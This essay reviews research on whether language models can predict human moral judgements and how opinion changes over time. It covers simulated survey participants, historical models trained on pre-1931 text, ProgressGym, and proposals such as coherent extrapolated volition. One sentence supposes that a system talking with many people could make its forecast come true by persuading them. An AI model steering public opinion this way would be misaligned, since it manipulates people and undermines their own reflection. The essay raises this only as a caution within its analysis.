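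*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two strategies for drawing sound conclusions from simulated participants. Researchers can try to make the simulated answers realistic enough to replace human ones, or they can collect some human answers and use them to correct the simulated ones. For example, if a model predicts 70% approval on average across a thousand practices, and its forecasts average 6 points too high for the hundred practices that people also judged, the corrected average is 64%. The correction works only if those hundred practices are similar to the others. If a superhuman system invents the practices, people may be able to judge only the least unusual ones.

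### Where the forecasts get worse

These experiments produced new results, mostly on familiar subjects. Even if the message in an unpublished experiment is new, Americans have usually written plenty about its subject and made the same kinds of argument in print.

Forecasts are less accurate outside surveys. According to taz, GPT-4's predictions were much worse when the researchers tested it on 15 large studies with field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports that a model identified the right outcome for 78% of the conclusions in 276 field experiments. The model did worse on studies involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas, which are the most relevant to predicting values.

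Models also have trouble predicting interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. *The AI interviewer* cites a study that used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A main effect might be that people approve of merging more when a company calls it "inheriting memories". An interaction might be that this wording reassures people whose mothers are alive but offends people whose mothers have died. Main effects can often be predicted by knowing which words people like, but predicting an interaction requires knowing why they like them. Novel situations are likely to involve many interactions, because they bring together considerations that people have only met separately.

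### Centaur

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained on people's choices could predict their behaviour in experiments outside its training data. They took Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The training scored only its predictions of the participants' responses, not of the experimenters' instructions. They added new parameters, which increased the model's size by 0.15%.

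Binz and colleagues tested the result, called Centaur, on new participants and on three increasingly unfamiliar experiments. The first replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets but kept the underlying task. The second was a gambling task with three options, where the closest training experiments had two. The third was about logical reasoning, which the experimenters had deliberately left out of the training data. The table converts each model's average penalty to e^(−penalty), the typical probability that the model assigned to the response a person actually made.

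| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | No comparison |

The specialised model did badly when the experiment gained a third option, while Centaur adapted well. This is an advantage, although Centaur's training data included gambling tasks with more than three options. The logic result is less impressive because the questions were based on an American law school admission test that offers five answers. If every response was a choice among five, giving each answer equal probability would have done as well as Centaur.

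Centaur also predicted choices well in six other kinds of experiments, including one on moral decisions. Smaller models and models without the extra training didn't do so consistently.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) raises a serious criticism of how these tests work. To predict a person's tenth choice, Centaur is normally given the nine choices that the person really made. The paper examines what happens when Centaur has to continue from its own choices instead. In one task, the better option changes partway through. People notice and switch, but Centaur tended to keep repeating the same choice.

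A model can predict well and still do this. For example, if people repeat their previous choice 90% of the time, a program that always predicts a repeat is right 90% of the time, but it never switches when it produces a whole sequence by itself. Binz and colleagues had run such simulations on three other tasks and found that Centaur behaved much as people do, so the problem depends on the task. The problem would matter for any forecast of how opinions develop, because the model would have to base each step on its own earlier predictions.

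Bowers and colleagues, as summarised by Schröder and colleagues, argued that Centaur had not been given difficult enough tests, that it may behave implausibly because it doesn't share the limits of human thought, and that it is unclear how to extract a psychological theory from it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also considers whether matching people's behaviour is evidence of thinking as they do. A learner that only has to predict values doesn't need to supply a theory, but the first two criticisms affect how far its predictions can be trusted.

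### Moral scenarios with a few words changed

Schröder and colleagues set a more difficult test. They argue that language models generalise to text that looks like their training text, which isn't the same as generalising to situations with a similar meaning. To test this, they reworded 30 of the scenarios Dillion and colleagues had used, keeping most of the words but changing the meaning.

One scenario reads "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him". On a scale from −4 (immoral) to 4 (moral), people rated it −2.94 on average, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated it −3.90. The experimenters then changed one letter, so that "shame" became "shave" and the scenario described a haircut instead of an assault. People's average rating rose by 3.42 points to 0.48, while the model's rose by only 0.08 points to −3.82, still close to the lowest possible rating.

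The next table shows this scenario and seven others.

| Original and reworded scenario | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Pays debts before buying things for themselves / food for their children | 2.56 / −0.32 | 3.70 / 3.81 |
| Closed the lift door on an elderly neighbour / mosquito | −2.36 / 1.22 | −3.47 / −3.28 |
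| Stopped his wife leaving home or meeting others / leaving earth or meeting aliens | −3.00 / −0.06 | −3.98 / −3.67 |
| Took in a sister's children because she was very unwell / too lenient | 3.40 / 1.90 | 3.89 / 3.77 |
| Refused a job with a maker of weapons / cancer treatments, on principle | 2.40 / 1.42 | 3.86 / 3.79 |
| Broke / took a wounded fighter's hand to get information | −2.30 / −1.16 | −3.94 / −2.59 |
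| Copied a classmate's exam answers / notes about the exam | −2.24 / −1.27 | −3.80 / −2.37 |

When the wording changed, the model's ratings moved further than people's did in the last two rows but barely moved in the other six. Across these eight scenarios, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's is 0.99 for the original wording and 0.43 for the new wording.

A high correlation over a large set of ordinary scenarios can hide such failures. Suppose people rate half of 464 scenarios at 3 and half at −3, and a model agrees exactly except on 12 scenarios, six from each half, where it gives the opposite rating. The correlation is 1 − 2 × 12/464, or about 0.95, the figure Dillion and colleagues found. A model with this correlation could be excellent on everything people commonly write about and completely wrong on a dozen unusual cases. If a superhuman system brings about mostly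 unusual cases, its average accuracy on ordinary ones is weak evidence of how it will do.

The experiment has weaknesses. Some of the new sentences are so odd that a model might reasonably take them for typing errors. People also agreed less about many of the reworded scenarios, which makes their average rating harder to predict. People's ratings didn't always follow the meaning either. For example, they gave 3.14 to someone who drove an hour out of their way to pick up a friend, and 3.01 to someone who drove a second out of their way. But Schröder and colleagues also found notable discrepancies with Centaur, and different models rated the new scenarios very differently, so the models can't all be right about what people think.

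Schröder and colleagues also cite a mathematical proof that no practical procedure can use observations of people to find a program that responds as they do to every possible input. The proof implies that there will be mistakes, but it doesn't show how many or where. It would also apply to a superhuman learner with limited computing power.

### Ordinary changes of context

In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) varied the circumstances more naturally than the reworded scenarios, which were designed to mislead a model. They wrote 50 versions of each of six actions, including stealing, euthanasia and killing to protect someone, and asked 101 people whether they would blame, support or stay neutral about the person who acted. Prompted models matched the majority's answer only about 30% of the time on average, no better than guessing among the three options.

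Morlat and colleagues built a method that groups the versions of an action by how people judged them, then uses a language model to list the circumstances that distinguish each group. It matched the majority about 60% of the time. The comparison with the prompted models favours their method, because only their method learned from the participants' judgements. But it suggests that some of what people think about these cases is easier to learn from their judgements than from a model's general knowledge. The 30% figure is also uncertain, because only about 17 people judged each scenario and the scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the majority might change with a different group.

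In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. About 59% of people supported the farmer and 18% blamed him. The description mentions no weapon, but the method's list of circumstances included an armed attacker. People who supported the farmer may have imagined a weapon too. Predicting a judgement from a short description often means predicting which missing details readers will fill in. Readers have had less practice filling in details about merging than about strangers in the dark.

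### The same verdict with different motives

A model can also predict people's verdicts correctly while misrepresenting how they see the case. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of people, 867 in all, had rated the physician's moral character and possible motives on scales from 1 to 6. Five models rated the same things on the same scales while playing people with similar ages, genders and occupations.

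The table shows how much the average ratings changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent, compared with the smaller group of people.

| | Moral character | Sense of duty | Wish to help others | Wish to harm a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | +2.55 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +3.62 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
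| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +2.21 | +4.95 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.62 | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.93 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

DeepSeek-V3 predicts people's ratings of moral character almost exactly, but comparing only those ratings would miss its errors on kindness and hostility. People thought that a physician who reported the fraud was dutiful, no kinder than one who stayed silent, and somewhat more hostile to colleagues. DeepSeek-V3 predicted that they would see the physician who reported it as kinder and slightly less hostile.

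The difference could affect predictions about new cases. Suppose we learn that the physician had a grudge against the colleague who sent the bills, and this raises the hostility rating by 3 points. In the human data, each extra point of hostility went with a character rating about 0.14 points lower, so we might expect people's character rating to drop by about 0.4 points. The link was weaker in four of the five models, and close to zero in some, so those four would probably predict too small a drop. Wu and Dreher caution that these correlations between ratings don't show how people or models reached their judgements.

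High correlations were misleading here too. Llama-3.1-8B's character ratings correlated at 0.92 with people's across the four versions of the story, yet it rated the physician who went to the newspaper almost the same as the one who stayed silent (4.08 and 4.09). With only four averages to compare, a model can miss an important contrast and still have a high correlation.

All five models were post-trained assistants, and Wu and Dreher consider post-training one of several possible explanations. An assistant trained to be generous about people's motives might describe whistleblowers generously even if the underlying model could predict that people would be more suspicious of them.

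### Whether larger and newer models do better

The clearest improvement with ability came between two early models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked models and experts to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The forecasts' correlation with the measured effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.89 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. This was a single experiment, but it suggests that models gained the ability to forecast people's average reactions from one generation to the next.

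The 2026 results are less encouraging, and larger models didn't reliably make smaller errors. Wu and Dreher tested models ranging from one with 8 billion parameters to much larger ones such as DeepSeek-V3, and each missed people's average ratings by a similar amount, typically 1.1 to 1.4 points on the six-point scale. The smallest model underestimated how much reporting the fraud improved people's view of the physician. DeepSeek-V3 came close to the human figure, but the other three overestimated it by a factor of about two, much as GPT-4 did with treatment effects.

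The experiment shows that a more capable assistant doesn't automatically model people better, but a superhuman learner might not make the same mistakes. The experiment used only five models, all from 2024 or 2025, and one story, which isn't enough to establish a trend. Post-training may also hide progress in the underlying base models.

Training on human responses seems to help more reliably. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues further trained a model with only 14 billion parameters on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies not included in the training, its predictions were 36% closer to the spread of people's answers than before. As with Maia in chess, a model gets better at predicting what people do by learning directly from it. But nobody can collect such responses for a situation that nobody can yet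 describe, or from people in the future, so forecasts of opinion decades ahead need a different kind of test.

### People who write little

Some people have written much less of the text a model learns from than others have. Bickley reports that GPT-4's forecasts of the American survey experiments were broadly accurate across demographic groups, though somewhat more accurate for white people and Republicans. This is evidence against the simplest worry, that models can predict only the people who often post their opinions online.

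But forecasts can be accurate for a group without reflecting anything specific to it. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 5 points among the majority and by 4 points among a minority. A model that has no information about the minority and predicts 5 points for everyone will be off by only 1 point for the minority. It will fail when the minority's experience leads them to react differently, for example to a message praising a hospital that has treated them badly. Such messages may be too rare in a collection of survey experiments to have much effect on the overall correlation.

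Other studies are less encouraging. *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that GPT-4's forecasts of field experiments were less accurate for studies on gender and for those outside the West. Schröder and colleagues cite research in which models failed to reproduce cultural diversity even when prompted to play people from different cultures. Wu and Dreher's models changed their ratings very little when told to play people of different ages and occupations. Wu and Dreher also cite a comparison of 15 models with seven large social surveys, in which the models' answers varied less than people's.

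Predicting one person's answers is harder still. Some researchers build "digital twins", models meant to answer as a particular person would. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) reports on a study which found that these models don't yet reproduce those people's views. Part of the difficulty is that errors about individuals can cancel out in an average. Suppose half the people in a village love a new clinic and the other half hate it. A model that predicts everyone is neutral would get the average right but be wrong about every villager.

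More text from the majority won't fix this, nor will a more capable learner if the text contains no trace of what the others think. Surveying the others would help train and check the model, but people who write little are often hard to survey too. For example, servants whose employers described them in letters as cheerful about rising at four left no answers to compare with a forecast.

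## Language models trained only on old texts

Forecasts of opinion decades ahead normally take decades to check, but we can check those of a *historical language model* now, because it is trained only or mainly on text written before a chosen date. For example, we could ask a model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier whether a surgeon may take a kidney from a healthy man to save his twin brother. No surgeon did this successfully until 1954, so the people who wrote the training text never had to judge it, much as today's authors have never had to judge merging. We could then compare the model's answer with the record of what people came to think about organ donation.

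*Vintage Large Language Models*, the transcript of an undated talk, compares the method to backtesting, in which investors test a strategy on past prices. For example, researchers could give a model whose training data ends in 2019 the first reports of the pandemic and see whether it could predict the next six months. The same test would work for moral questions, provided the training data includes nothing written after the cutoff.

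### Building a model that stops in 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and law reports. They used only texts from before 1931 because the American copyright on those texts has expired.

Keeping later text out is difficult because a scan of an 1890 novel may include a 1970 introduction, and a library may have recorded the wrong date. The team filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but talkie can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier, smaller version could also describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. If even one token in ten thousand came from after 1930, talkie's training data would include 26 million such tokens, about as many as 200 long books.

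*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913. The model still produced information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers found that some later text had passed the date filter because the recorded date for a journal or other series could be the year the series began, even for volumes published decades later.

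Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may have leaked in too, and are harder to detect than facts. A model that describes the Civil Rights Act was obviously trained on later text, but a statement that children of different races should share a school may have come from a writer in 1964 or a reformer in 1890.

Poor scans are another problem. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on the same texts typed out by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI-based software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into old documents.

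Training the model to converse can also introduce modern attitudes. Levine and colleagues took training examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, but they also used one of Anthropic's Claude models to grade talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After this training, an earlier version wrote in the numbered lists popular on websites. A modern grader could similarly make talkie more tactful about race or marriage than the people whose writing it learned from. Luo and colleagues were stricter and allowed only answers whose words, apart from common function words, came from an old source passage. But they still used modern models to write many of the questions and choose among the answers.

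Even with a perfect cutoff, it would be unclear whose opinions the model has learned. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, most of them American. The views of servants who couldn't write are missing from this text, as they were from their employers' letters. This matters particularly when researchers compare a historical model with opinion polls, because pollsters also question people who never published anything. A model could represent its authors' views perfectly, and its answers could still differ from the results of the first poll taken after its cutoff.

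### How surprising later events were

Levine and colleagues tested talkie's predictions of the future by measuring its surprisal, per byte of text, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from a *New York Times* feature. A 100-byte description with a surprisal of 120 bits would score 1.2. Average surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise around the cutoffs of several historical models, using 2,344 events from Wikipedia. Llama 3.1, which was presumably trained on text about all of these events, showed no such rise.

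These results suggest that the cutoffs mostly work, but they are weak evidence about moral forecasting. A model may assign a low probability to a description of the first moon landing because it contains the words "Apollo" and "astronaut". It may also assign a low probability to a law passing, yet correctly predict that most people would approve of the law.

Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain each event and say when it happened. For events before their cutoffs, the conversational version of talkie answered correctly 34.5% of the time and TypewriterLM at most 6.2%. For later events, talkie scored 0.0% and TypewriterLM at most 0.1%. TypewriterLM's low score on later events could understate how much leaked into its training data, because a model that can't recall most of what it was supposed to learn probably can't recall most of what leaked in either. If it recalls both equally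 well, a score of 0.1% means it had read about roughly 1.5% of the later events.

Historical models are also far from superhuman. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on modern web text, and talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests, even after they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. They also gave old-text models a few example programs and asked for new ones. Larger models did better, but the improvement was slow, and every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, a model produced a program to decode a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus. The improvement with size is some evidence that larger models can go further beyond their text, at least in programming. Levine and colleagues plan to measure whether forecasts of events also improve with size, but had not done so when they released talkie.

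### Speaking for the people of the past

A historical model's forecasts are of little use if the model misrepresents the people whose opinions it starts from. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 866 questions built from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question asks for an answer suited to a particular time, and often to a particular kind of writer.

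One question is how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The expected answer comes from Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist, who wrote in 1922 that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote about the subject. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 colonial government report that credited Macaulay. Both are authentic opinions of the period, so a model that gave the same answer for everyone would misrepresent some people's views.

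Underwood and colleagues scored models in two ways. The first compared the probability a model gave the real answer with those it gave wrong or anachronistic answers. The version of talkie without conversational training did best on this test. On tasks that called for a short passage in a given style, it gave the real answer the highest probability 25% of the time, versus 14% for its twin trained on the modern web.

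When the models wrote their own answers, recent commercial models did much better. On a scale where real answers from the period average 90, GPT-5.6 scored 72 on the hardest writing tasks and the conversational version of talkie scored 33. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 26, so general progress in AI has made models better at imitating the past. The recent models still exaggerate the period, for instance by making women too pious and adding "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have used them.

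Asking one of these stronger models to pretend that it is 1930 may not work, because its training data covers later events. Research cited by Yakura and colleagues, whose own experiment is described below, found that models don't reliably ignore later knowledge when told to. For now, testing forecasts requires much weaker models than the ones that write most convincingly as people of the past.

### Putting poll questions to talkie

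In *Time Machine Experiments* (September 2026), Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared talkie's moral views with old polls. They chose 12 questions, eight from the polling company Gallup and four from the General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972. The topics included contraception, the death penalty, spanking and interracial marriage.

The experimenters turned each question into an unfinished sentence. For example, a 1936 Gallup question asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. In talkie's version, a married woman takes a paying job in those circumstances, and the model has to complete the sentence with a one-word judgement and then a reason. They sampled 25 completions of each sentence and noted which side the model usually took. On euthanasia and spanking, it often answered each way.

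Talkie's usual side matched the majority in the oldest available poll on five of the eight Gallup questions. Coin tosses would match at least five about 36% of the time, so this is very weak evidence that the model represents public opinion. The comparison also can't cleanly test forecasting, because no poll recorded what the public thought in 1930. Gallup began polling in 1935 and first asked some of these questions in the 1960s. If talkie's answer differs from a 1962 poll result, the answer may misrepresent what the writers of its training texts thought, those writers may have differed from the public, or public opinion may have changed.

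In the main experiment, Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 adults in Britain and the United States to interact with either talkie or GPT-5.5. Participants tried to predict the model's moral judgements and could also ask it questions. Before and after the interaction, they rated on a seven-point scale how much people today and people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good.

At first, both groups thought people had valued these things more a century ago than today. After the session, the average rating for people a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group but only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. Ratings for people today barely changed. Talking to talkie therefore made participants think less well of the past, at least when they were asked again a few minutes later.

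This is good evidence about how the participants reacted, but it doesn't show that talkie's answers about 1930 were accurate. A fluent model with invented opinions might have had the same effect. Many participants also asked talkie about women's rights, race and homosexuality, where they expected its answers to differ most from their own. Their opinion of how kind people were in 1930 may have fallen because of those answers.

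### Nine centuries of moral change

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested forecasts of moral change more directly. They collected 38 gigabytes of text, mostly in English, dating from 1221 to 2022. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they further trained two sizes of Llama 3 on that century's text. The resulting 18 models stood in for the people of each century.

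These stand-ins are weak because Llama 3 had already been trained on a vast amount of modern text, and further training on medieval documents doesn't reliably remove what it learned. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models have limited ability to reflect how values changed. A system that predicts the "nineteenth century" in this experiment is predicting a modern model with further training on nineteenth-century books.

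To measure values, Qiu and colleagues asked each model 5,104 questions and summarised its answers as 19 numbers. In the forecasting task, a system receives preferences from one century after another, and its score depends on how closely its own 19 numbers match those of the stand-ins:

U = Σₙ Σₘ max (k ≥ m) similarity(century k, system at step n)

For each century m, the formula takes the system's best match among century m and all later ones. This gives more weight to resembling later people, because a best match with the twenty-first century counts for every m, while one with the thirteenth counts only once.

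Qiu and colleagues compared three strategies. The simplest trains the system on the current century's preferences and makes no forecast. First-order extrapolation continues the latest trend in a straight line, while second-order extrapolation also continues any change in its speed. If support for a practice went from 20% to 30% to 45%, a straight line would put it at 60% in the next century, and the second-order method would put it at 65%. (The equation in the paper, read literally, is one order lower than this description, so the exact procedure is unclear.)

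The systems were trained with either RLHF, which uses a reward model's scores, or DPO, which uses people's preferences directly. The table gives each strategy's best score on the forecasting task, where higher is better.

| Training method | Follow current values | First-order extrapolation | Second-order extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 23.3 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| DPO | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |

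More extrapolation improved results with RLHF but slightly hurt them with DPO. A system that made no forecast got the best score. Across all the tasks, first-order extrapolation always did worse than at least one of the two other methods, but it did worse than both in only one case. Qiu and colleagues suggested that moral change may be more complicated than a straight line, but they called their results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive".

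That caution seems right. The second-order method forecast two centuries ahead and the first-order method only one, so the comparison changed both the method and the forecasting distance. Some training runs also damaged a system's ability to follow instructions, which could lower its score for reasons unrelated to moral change. In a separate task that rewarded matching the current century, second-order extrapolation with RLHF beat the strategy designed for that purpose. Qiu and colleagues attributed this result to its greater stability in training.

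### Modern models and recent surveys

Surveys are better evidence of what people think than old books are, but they cover a much shorter period. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions every few years. The researchers divided Chinese respondents into 28 groups and American respondents into 23, by sex, age, education and income. They gave models a group's earlier answer to a question and had them predict the group's answer in 2017 or 2018. In one version, they also told the models about major news events that seemed relevant to the values involved.

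The largest improvement over an untrained model was 31% on questions from training and 34% on new ones. American groups changed their answers more than Chinese groups, and in both countries younger groups were more sensitive to outside events. But modern models were probably trained on text from 2017 and 2018, including discussion of the surveys, so hindsight may explain part of these results.

The test also counted only each group's most common answer. On a yes-or-no question, a rise in approval from 52% to 90% would count as no change, while a rise from 49% to 51% would count as a reversal. A model that repeated the earlier answer could be marked correct in the first case despite missing a large shift in opinion.

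A more revealing test used the General Social Survey. On older results, language models' forecasts beat standard statistical methods, such as extending a linear trend, by a factor of about 2.2. The 2024 results are a fairer test for GPT-4o because they came after its training. The model predicted that attitudes would keep getting more liberal, but they became less liberal. The reversal appeared across demographic groups but was concentrated among Republicans and young adults.

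GPT-4o seems to have failed to predict a backlash. A forecaster who assumes that a trend will continue can do well for years and fail only at the turning points, where a forecast would be most useful. But this evidence comes from one model and one round of one survey. If attitudes become more liberal again by 2034, GPT-4o will have been right about the direction over ten years and wrong about the first few. A superhuman learner might predict both movements, but nobody can infer that from its accuracy during a steady trend.

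### Soares's test

Soares proposed a test to Barnett that uses a model trained only on text up to 1990, or on text that excludes everything written by the community concerned with AI risk. The tester asks the model what superintelligent machines should do, using the term in the sense the statistician I. J. Good gave it in the 1960s. The model passes if it invents an indirect way of specifying values, such as aiming at what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. Soares expected the models then in development to fail.

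Nobody appears to have run this test. The historical models that Luo and colleagues list include small ones whose training data ends between 1900 and 1963 and larger ones whose data ends between 1913 and 1946. Several finance researchers have also trained models with a cutoff in each year from 2000 to 2024. None of these models has a 1990 cutoff. A model with a 2000 cutoff would be a fairly good substitute, because Yudkowsky didn't publish coherent extrapolated volition until 2004. However, the largest of these has only 4 billion parameters.

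*Vintage Large Language Models* proposes a similar experiment, in which a model trained only on text up to 1989 tries to reinvent the web, quantum computing and other later ideas. The talk suggests that much of the best text from around 1990 survives, including scientific papers and encyclopedias, but far less casual conversation than on today's internet. One solution is to train a weak model on authentic text and have it write more text for a stronger one. Another is to train a modern model on documents labeled by date and ask it to answer as of 1990, though it might still use what it learned from later documents. Copyright is also an obstacle, since most books published between 1931 and 1990 are still protected.

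A failure would be hard to interpret, because the model might have read too little to reason well. Success would be more informative, but the idea may have been fairly close to what philosophers had already written. Well before 1990, some had defined right action as what an impartial and fully informed observer would approve of. A model could apply this definition to machines and still be unable to work out what such an observer would say about merging. Soares himself thought his test was only tangentially related to the ability he cared about.

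### Why later opinion is not the same as reflective endorsement

Later opinion is a convenient test because it is on record, while reflective endorsement mostly isn't. But public opinion, like one person's preferences, can change through pressure and persuasion as well as reflection. It can also change without any individual changing their mind, as older people die and younger ones replace them.

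Suppose a town's letters say that servants don't mind rising at four, but forty years later most employers there think it cruel to ask. The employers may have listened to their servants and been ashamed. Or a factory may have opened nearby and made servants hard to find, and the employers who bought gas stoves may now look down on those who didn't. A model needs information about wages and stoves to predict the change in the second case. To predict what the employers would have endorsed on reflection, it needs information about how they would have responded to what the servants could have told them.

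Whether a model is right also depends on when we check. The United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. A model trained only on texts from before 1910 might be right about the ban and wrong about the repeal, or the other way round. The repeal was arguably the more considered judgement, because Americans had lived with the ban for 13 years. But they also wanted jobs and tax revenue during the Depression, so it's hard to say how much of the change came from learning that the ban had been a mistake.

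ProgressGym's scoring rule avoids these questions by giving more weight to later centuries. Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about which direction counts as moral progress, but a system that resembles later people scores better whatever those people believe. The General Social Survey raises the same difficulty, because the reversal in 2024 shows that GPT-4o's forecast of public opinion was wrong, but not whether people had reconsidered or merely reacted.

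A system that talks to enough people could make its forecast come true by persuading them, and its accuracy would then be no evidence that they had reflected well. Qiu and colleagues simulate this influence in another task, where they train the stand-ins for people on the system's own output before moving to the next century.

Predicting later opinion can still help, because some later people learned something relevant. Doctors and families saw what happened to kidney donors, and what they wrote is better evidence about donation than anything written in 1930. To use later opinion, someone has to decide which changes came from such experience and which from pressure or convenience. If the employers never listened to their servants, a model that correctly predicted what they would have thought after listening would fail a test based on later opinion.

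## What people would endorse after long reflection

The town's employers never listened to their servants, so there is no record of what listening would have led them to think. To predict this, a learner first needs to know what the listening would involve, such as how many servants would speak, for how long, and whether their employers could dismiss them afterwards. Some AI safety researchers have proposed similar descriptions of how people in general would reflect. These are examples of *indirect specification*, which means giving a machine a procedure that determines the answer instead of the answer itself. The machine then has to predict what answer the procedure would produce.

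### Three proposals

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. A learner can predict this volition by correcting one false belief. Predicting how Fred would want an AI to behave is much harder, since he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of one. He would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he can't yet ask. Yudkowsky expected different possible future Freds to give different answers.

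Coherent extrapolated volition applies the idea to all of humanity. An AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own idea of a good person, and had matured together for longer. It would then look for wishes that many people share. Yudkowsky illustrates the third condition with Fred, who decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. Fred actually hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The fourth condition requires predicting how billions of people would influence one another.

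Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how far a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. The distance is short for Fred, who would accept box B immediately. At a long distance, a person would find his own extrapolated volition incomprehensible.

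The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach *indirect normativity*. Pablo's *Indirect normativity*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of specifying an AI's values as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses Yudkowsky's proposal as one version. In another version, the machine does whatever is morally right and uses its greater intelligence to work out what that is. It would have to predict moral truths, if there are any, and people's considered opinions would only be evidence about them.

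Christiano (2012) tried to make the approach precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises it, the proposal consists of a mathematical model of one human brain and a simulated environment in which that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good. The machine's values are whatever the brain comes up with. To Christiano's knowledge, this was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if a machine simply pursued it, though he didn't think it was an adequate way to control AI.

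In *formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, Christiano added that the simulated person would have unlimited computing power. The person would probably begin by creating pleasant surroundings and company, perhaps copies of themselves or simulations of other people. A learner would have to predict only one final output, but that output could depend on whom the person created in the first week.

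### Why greater ability should help

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good a person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. If that process has a single outcome, the definition gives one answer, even though nobody can carry out the process.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this with counting the prime numbers below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. The count is exactly defined, but no computer could check the numbers one by one. Mathematicians can still estimate it. The fraction of numbers below a large N that are prime is roughly 1 / ln N, which here is about one in 9 × 10²⁹. A better mathematician could give a more accurate estimate.

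A learner might predict the outcome of centuries of reflection without simulating them. Most people are already confident that the person in Christiano's proposal wouldn't choose to torture everyone. A superhuman learner could reach many more conclusions like this. Researchers could check some of its forecasts for short periods of reflection by giving people a month to read and argue about a question.

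One participant in the discussion objected that an exact definition may not contain the evidence a machine needs in a usable form. For example, the definition might store the person's brain scan only as a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the scan. The definition would still determine an answer, but a machine with no other information couldn't even work out that the person would reject torture. Christiano hoped the machine would realise it could learn about the process by watching people or asking them. A language model starts in a better position than the machine in the objection because it has read what people wrote about how and why they changed their minds.

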